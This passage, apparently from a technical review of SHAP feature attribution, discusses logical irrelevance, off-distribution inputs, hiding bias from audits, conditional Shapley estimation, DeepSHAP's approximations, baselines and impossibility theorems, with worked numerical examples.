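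All ten developers whom Okeson and colleagues first interviewed used such averaged rankings, even though some knew of their drawbacks. The researchers then showed seven of them the usual ranking, followed by three others based on the range of the scores, the range without outliers, and how often a feature was in the top three. The extra rankings helped some participants find suspicious data, such as patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20. They also made participants less sure that they understood the model, as the researchers had hoped. Several worried about the time it would take to compare four rankings. The study can only suggest that the idea is worth pursuing, because it tested just seven people and all of them saw the usual ranking first.

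Neither work mentions Kumar and colleagues or discusses additivity. Both accept that people misuse SHAP and propose better practice, without changing the scores for individual predictions.

### Logically irrelevant features

Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and their collaborators, who work on logic-based explanations, have since argued that Shapley values are themselves misleading as importance scores. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) set out to compare SHAP's scores with exact Shapley values, and found that even the exact values can give credit to features that are irrelevant in a precise logical sense, and none to features that are relevant. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing those features at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. A sufficient set is minimal if no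 feature can be dropped from it without losing sufficiency. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and otherwise irrelevant.

Their smallest example has two features, each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. In one version, the model's output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, the output is −5 if x₂ = 0 and 3 if x₂ = 1. At the input (1, 1), fixing x₁ guarantees an output of 1, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not. The average output is 0. Knowing only x₁ gives an expected output of 1, knowing only x₂ gives 2, and knowing both gives 1:

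| Order of joining | Added by x₁ | Added by x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 1 | 0 |
| x₂, then x₁ | −1 | 2 |
| Average (attribution) | 0 | 1 |

The relevant feature scores 0 and the irrelevant one receives all the credit. Because the features are independent, conditional and marginal expectations give the same scores.

This also happens without carefully chosen outputs such as −5 and 3. Huang and Marques-Silva also consider a simple switch, which outputs x₂ if x₁ = 1 and x₃ if x₁ = 0. At x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1, the output is 0 and x₃ is irrelevant, yet its Shapley value is 1/8. In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), Marques-Silva and Huang give a decision tree with four yes-or-no features in which the only irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean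 functions with any number of variables.

Later work extended the result beyond classifiers, for which a critic could object to averaging class labels as if they were numbers. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) covers further Boolean functions and regression models. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) find the same result in a regression model with two continuous inputs and a continuous range of outputs.

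The arithmetic is correct, and the SHAP scores do have a meaning. Someone who learns only that x₂ = 1 should raise their expected output from 0 to 2, and SHAP scores include that increase as a contribution. Relevance is a different notion of importance, based on whether a value is needed to guarantee the output. It is also all-or-nothing. If the output must match exactly, a feature that adds a thousandth of a point is as relevant as one that adds a hundred points.

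The examples do refute a common reading of the scores, that a feature with a score of 0 had no influence on the prediction. In the two-feature model, x₁ alone determines the output, and its score is 0 only because a gain of 1 and a loss of 1 cancel out. Lundberg and Lee's axioms allow this, because they guarantee that a feature that never adds anything scores 0, but not the converse.

Marques-Silva and colleagues now attribute the problem to the value function rather than the Shapley value. They propose a value function that equals 1 if the known features are sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. It resembles the games that Shapley and Martin Shubik used in 1954 to measure voting power, where a coalition either wins or loses. With their function, x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0 in the two-feature example, and an irrelevant feature always scores 0.

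Checking sufficiency over all possible inputs is usually too slow, so their program, nuSHAP, checks it on a sample. They compared its rankings with SHAP's on ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits, mainly for the top five features, and found essentially no correlation. This shows that the two notions of importance differ greatly in practice, but it doesn't show which one users need.

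Unlike SHAP values, the new scores always add up to 1 and are never negative, so they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output, or by how much. The objections of Kumar and colleagues also apply to them. For the product A·B, both features are needed to guarantee an output of 6, so each scores 1/2 regardless of its value. If C is a copy of B and nuSHAP checks sufficiency on the original data, A scores 2/3 while B and C score 1/6 each, the same 4:1:1 split as before.

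## Unrealistic inputs, concealed bias and deep networks

To compute marginal scores, SHAP has to run the model on inputs that cannot occur. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with three features, x₁, x₂ and their product, x₃ = x₁x₂. For a case with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, x₃ must be 6. But to find the payoff when only x₁ and x₂ are known, SHAP keeps their values and fills in x₃ from other rows of the data, so it might run the model on (2, 3, −0.4). No such inputs appeared in the training data, so the model has learned little about them, yet its outputs for them affect the scores.

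The effect can be large. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are independent and average zero, and that the model's task is to predict x₃ itself. The training data can't distinguish between the formulas x₃, x₁x₂ and 2x₃ − x₁x₂, because all three give the same output for every real case. At (2, 3, 6) that output is 6 and the average output is 0, but the marginal scores are:

| Formula | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
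| x₃ | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| x₁x₂ | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2x₃ − x₁x₂ | −3 | −3 | 12 |

In the last row, x₃'s score is twice the whole output because the score depends on what the formula would return if x₃ differed from x₁x₂, which never happens. The conditional scores are 1, 1 and 4 for all three formulas.

In their 2022 survey, Chen and colleagues accept that marginal scores rely on unrealistic inputs, but they value the scores for showing which of several correlated features a model uses, for instance in debugging. The first two rows of the table support this, since the scores correctly show that one formula uses only x₃ and the other only x₁ and x₂. The defence is weaker for a deep network, whose outputs may be erratic on inputs far from its training data. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) argues that running a model on such inputs is not a controlled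 study of what it depends on.

Frye and colleagues also measured how often marginal explanations go wrong, using 10,000 simulated cases with 20 features. In 99% of cases, all the features were noisy readings of a single hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the rest, the first five features were readings of the opposite value, which made the case an outlier. An isolation forest, a tree-based method for detecting outliers, found them with perfect accuracy, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give the first five features the five highest scores. A quarter of the marginal explanations failed this test at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Conditional explanations failed far less often, although they had an advantage because the researchers knew the exact distribution of the data. The marginal method failed because it mixed readings of 0 from some cases with readings of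 1 from others, which created new outliers.

### SHAP as evidence of fairness

The same weakness matters more when a developer wants to hide a model's bias. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that LIME and SHAP can give innocuous explanations for a model that discriminates on real cases.

A reassuring SHAP plot is therefore poor evidence of fairness if it comes from someone who benefits from passing the audit. Discrimination affects real applicants, while the plot also reflects the model's behaviour on applicants who could not exist. An auditor with access to the model's decisions on real cases can compare approval and error rates between groups directly. SHAP may then help find which features contribute to a gap, but it can't show that no gap exists.

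When a developer isn't trying to conceal bias, errors from unrealistic inputs are accidental. They can raise the score of a sensitive feature as easily as lower it, and they may change when the developer retrains the model, which gives the developer a chance to notice them. Deliberate errors all favor the developer. A high score for ethnicity is worth investigating in either case, but a low score is reassuring only if the auditor trusts the developer. Even then, the model may be using features correlated with ethnicity.

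A search found no direct reply from Lundberg to Slack and colleagues. The closest is his argument on GitHub that finding out which features a model uses requires some off-distribution queries, which he illustrated with two perfectly correlated features. The argument is a good reason to run such queries, but it doesn't make their results reliable when the developer may have tampered with the model.

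In their 2021 paper on DeepSHAP, Chen, Lundberg and colleagues recommend sorting the data into clusters by traits such as age and sex, and using as background data only the cluster nearest to the person whose prediction is being explained. They suggest this could reduce the number of off-distribution inputs, since a 74-year-old's missing values would then come from people of similar age. But they don't test that benefit, and clusters based on age and sex don't prevent impossible combinations of other features.

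### Shapley values from realistic inputs

Frye and colleagues propose a more thorough remedy, computing conditional Shapley values with a second neural network. In one version, they train a generative model to produce realistic values for the missing features given the known ones, then average the original model's output over those values. In the other, they train a surrogate model to predict the original model's output when some features are hidden. The surrogate's squared error is smallest when its prediction equals the conditional expectation, so training pushes it towards the right value function. Training the surrogate also requires the original model's outputs only for real cases.

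To compare the methods, Frye and colleagues measured how well each value function predicted the model's full output from a subset of the features. The mean squared errors were:

| Dataset | Marginal | Generative model | Surrogate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

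An error of zero is impossible because the known features don't fully determine the output. The drug data have only ten yes-or-no features, so Frye and colleagues could calculate the lowest possible error, 0.0436, and the surrogate came very close to it. The marginal method was bound to do worse than an accurate conditional one, because this measure favours the conditional expectation by design. The table is good evidence that the surrogate estimates conditional values well, but not that users should want conditional values.

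Conditional scores can help in judging fairness. Frye and colleagues compared two neural networks that predict income from census data with equal accuracy and agree on 98.5% of people. Averaged over the dataset, the marginal score for sex was zero for one network but not for the other, while the conditional scores were similar for both. An auditor who cares about how a model treats real people would prefer the conditional scores here. But as in the body mass index example, they may give sex credit even if a model doesn't use it.

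The remedy also takes more work, because someone has to train and tune a new surrogate for every model, and users then have to rely on this second neural network to explain the first. A single generative model can serve all models that use the same data, but it is less accurate and needed roughly ten times as many model evaluations as the surrogate to reach the same precision. Chen and colleagues (2022) consider these two approaches the most promising ways to estimate conditional values, but warn that the results are hard to check because the true conditional expectations are usually unknown.

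Lundberg's own theoretical work leans towards the conditional expectation. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) describe 26 explanation methods as combinations of three choices: how to remove features, which aspect of the model's behaviour to explain, and how to summarise each feature's influence. They defend the Shapley value as the summary and argue that, for removal, only the conditional distribution is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. They also prove that several other ways of removing features approximate it. With conditional removal, an explanation describes the information that each feature carries. This position is hard to reconcile with the SHAP package, whose main algorithms use the marginal expectation, unless one accepts that the two expectations answer different questions.

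### How DeepSHAP passes credit back

DeepSHAP avoids the slow sampling of KernelSHAP by applying DeepLIFT's rules to one layer at a time:

1. Run the network on the input and on one background case, and record how much each unit's activation differs between the two.
2. Divide the difference in the final output among the units that feed into it. In a linear layer, each unit receives its weight times its own difference.
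3. Divide each unit's credit by its difference, to get a rate of credit per unit of change.
4. Split the unit's difference among the units or features before it, and multiply each share by that rate.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the credit reaches the input features, then average the results over many background cases.

If a very small network computes 2 × max(0, x₁ − x₂), with the input (3, 2) and the background case (0, 0), its hidden unit, max(0, x₁ − x₂), goes from 0 to 1 and its output goes from 0 to 2. DeepSHAP therefore gives the hidden unit a credit of 2 per unit of change. The unit's change of 1 consists of +3 from x₁ and −2 from x₂, so x₁ gets a score of 6 and x₂ gets a score of −4.

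The exact marginal Shapley values are 4 and −2. If x₁ joins first, it adds 6 and x₂ then takes away 4. If x₂ joins first, it has no effect, because the hidden unit is already at 0 and can't go lower, and x₁ then adds 2. DeepSHAP leaves out the second order because its usual rule, Rescale, uses only the change in a unit's output when all its inputs change together.

Chen and colleagues (2021) describe Rescale as treating all the inputs to a unit as a single player and dividing its credit among them in proportion. DeepLIFT's other rule, RevealCancel, forms two players, one from the inputs that push the unit up and one from those that push it down. In this example, RevealCancel gives the exact answer because each group contains one feature. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) draws the same distinction between the rules. More groups would allow a closer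 approximation, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of groups.

Passing credit from layer to layer is itself an approximation, guaranteed to be exact only if every layer is linear. The scores still add up to the difference in output, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSHAP may lack other desirable properties. For instance, two networks that compute the same function can receive different scores. They suggest using DeepSHAP for debugging and finding scientific leads, and say that exact methods or interpretable models may be more appropriate for high-stakes decisions. In their 2022 survey, they call DeepSHAP a biased estimator even of marginal Shapley values, and say they knew of no method designed for deep networks that estimates conditional ones.

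Attribution methods often disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Chen and colleagues (2021) tested DeepSHAP by deleting the features it ranked highest and measuring how much the prediction changed. Their model recognised handwritten zeros with 99.8% accuracy, using a neural network to extract features and a tree ensemble to classify them. When they deleted the top 10% of pixels, DeepSHAP did better than KernelSHAP and LIME and about as well as IME, a sampling method for Shapley values. It also ran roughly ten times faster than these alternatives. The approximation therefore seems good enough to find influential pixels. However, deleting pixels also creates off-distribution inputs, so this test has the same weakness as the scores it evaluates.

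### What the baseline changes

Each background case is a baseline, the point of comparison for the prediction. In the small network above, replacing the baseline (0, 0) with (0, 2) changes the scores from 6 and −4 to 2 and 0. The input and the baseline now have the same value of x₂, so x₂ can't receive any credit.

The same thing happens with images. Chen and colleagues trained a network to classify small colour photographs and explained its predictions for pictures of a black plane, a black horse and a black ostrich. The black pixels that made up the objects received almost no credit when the baseline was an all-black image, but a large share when the baselines were 1,000 random training images. Chen and colleagues found the same bias in IME and in Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. They had no independent measure of how important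 the black pixels were, but a method that rules out crediting them is unsuitable for these pictures.

This work also corrected the original version of DeepSHAP. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee compared the input with a single baseline, the average of the data. Chen and colleagues showed that computing marginal Shapley values instead requires comparing the input with each background case separately and averaging the resulting explanations. The two procedures give the same result for linear models but not always for neural networks.

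The 2022 survey points out that replacement values are sometimes unnecessary for text, because a language model that accepts inputs of any length can run without the missing words. This avoids the choice of baseline but does not ensure realistic inputs, since a sentence with half its words removed may still be unlike anything in the training data.

Chen and colleagues also propose using DeepSHAP to explain chains of models owned by different companies. If a bank's model uses another company's credit score, the bank can send the score's attribution to that company, which divides it among its own inputs without revealing its model. They present this as a possible safeguard against hidden discrimination. The companies would have to use the same background data and report their results honestly, so the method offers less protection against a company that wants to conceal bias.

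### The impossibility theorems

Better algorithms could remove DeepSHAP's approximation errors, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves limits that apply even to exact Shapley values. These limits concern what a user can infer from a score about how the output would change if one feature changed slightly and the others stayed the same. People often use SHAP to make this inference. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials which concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

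Their main theorem has three conditions:

- The attribution method is complete, meaning that the scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baseline data. It is also linear, meaning that if a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.
- The feature is continuous, and some of the baseline data lie outside the neighbourhood of x that interests the user.
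- The range of possible models is rich enough. For any behaviour inside the neighbourhood, it must include all continuous models that behave that way there and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models do not.

Suppose a user has any rule for deciding from the scores whether the output rises or falls with a feature. According to the theorem, the rule's success rate on the rising model where it does worst and its success rate on the falling model where it does worst can't add up to more than 1, the total the user would get by tossing a coin. The same is true of any other pair of local behaviours, such as "changes" and "stays constant".

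A model with one feature shows why. Completeness requires the feature's score to equal f(x), the model's output for an applicant, minus the average output. If f(x) is 10, the score is +6 when the average is 4 and −6 when it is 16. Changing the outputs for very different applicants alters the average but not the slope near this one. So whatever the score is, the model's output could be rising or falling with the feature near this applicant.

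The theorem is about worst-case models, so it rules out a guarantee but doesn't show that SHAP fails on the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result for the simple models axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the baseline average of xⁿ is between 1/2 and 1, the sign of the score at x = 1 contradicts the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

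They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten neural networks and explained 20 test cases per network, using KernelSHAP for the tabular data and a method that blocks out groups of pixels for the images. They used the explanations to predict whether raising or lowering a feature by up to 10% of its range would give the higher output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simple gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on the images.

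The first task was somewhat unfair to SHAP. The researchers took a higher score as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output, but even in a linear model this is wrong for every feature that is below its average. Ragodos and colleagues suggest dividing each score by the feature's difference from its average, which might have improved SHAP's results on tabular networks that were close to linear. The theorem doesn't have this weakness, because it covers every rule based on the scores, including this correction. Bilodeau and colleagues did not test DeepSHAP, and their image experiments scored single pixels, which rarely mean much on their own.

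Lundberg and Lee never promised that a score would give the local slope. In principle, choosing all the background data from inside the neighbourhood of interest could help, because the theorem's second condition would then fail and its conclusion would no longer follow. But the clusters that Chen and colleagues recommend are much broader than such a neighbourhood. Comparing a 74-year-old man with other men aged 62 to 75 doesn't show what would happen if his blood pressure fell slightly.

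For such questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model again. They calculate that if a model's output can't change faster than its inputs, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to test whether the model is sensitive to any of ten features, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so this approach works best for narrow questions.

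Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility result assumes that models can be complicated. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) has another impossibility result, which shows that scores for individual features can't represent even some very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for methods that score groups of features. Chen and colleagues (2022) likewise suggest grouping pixels into regions and words into sentences, although mainly to save computation.
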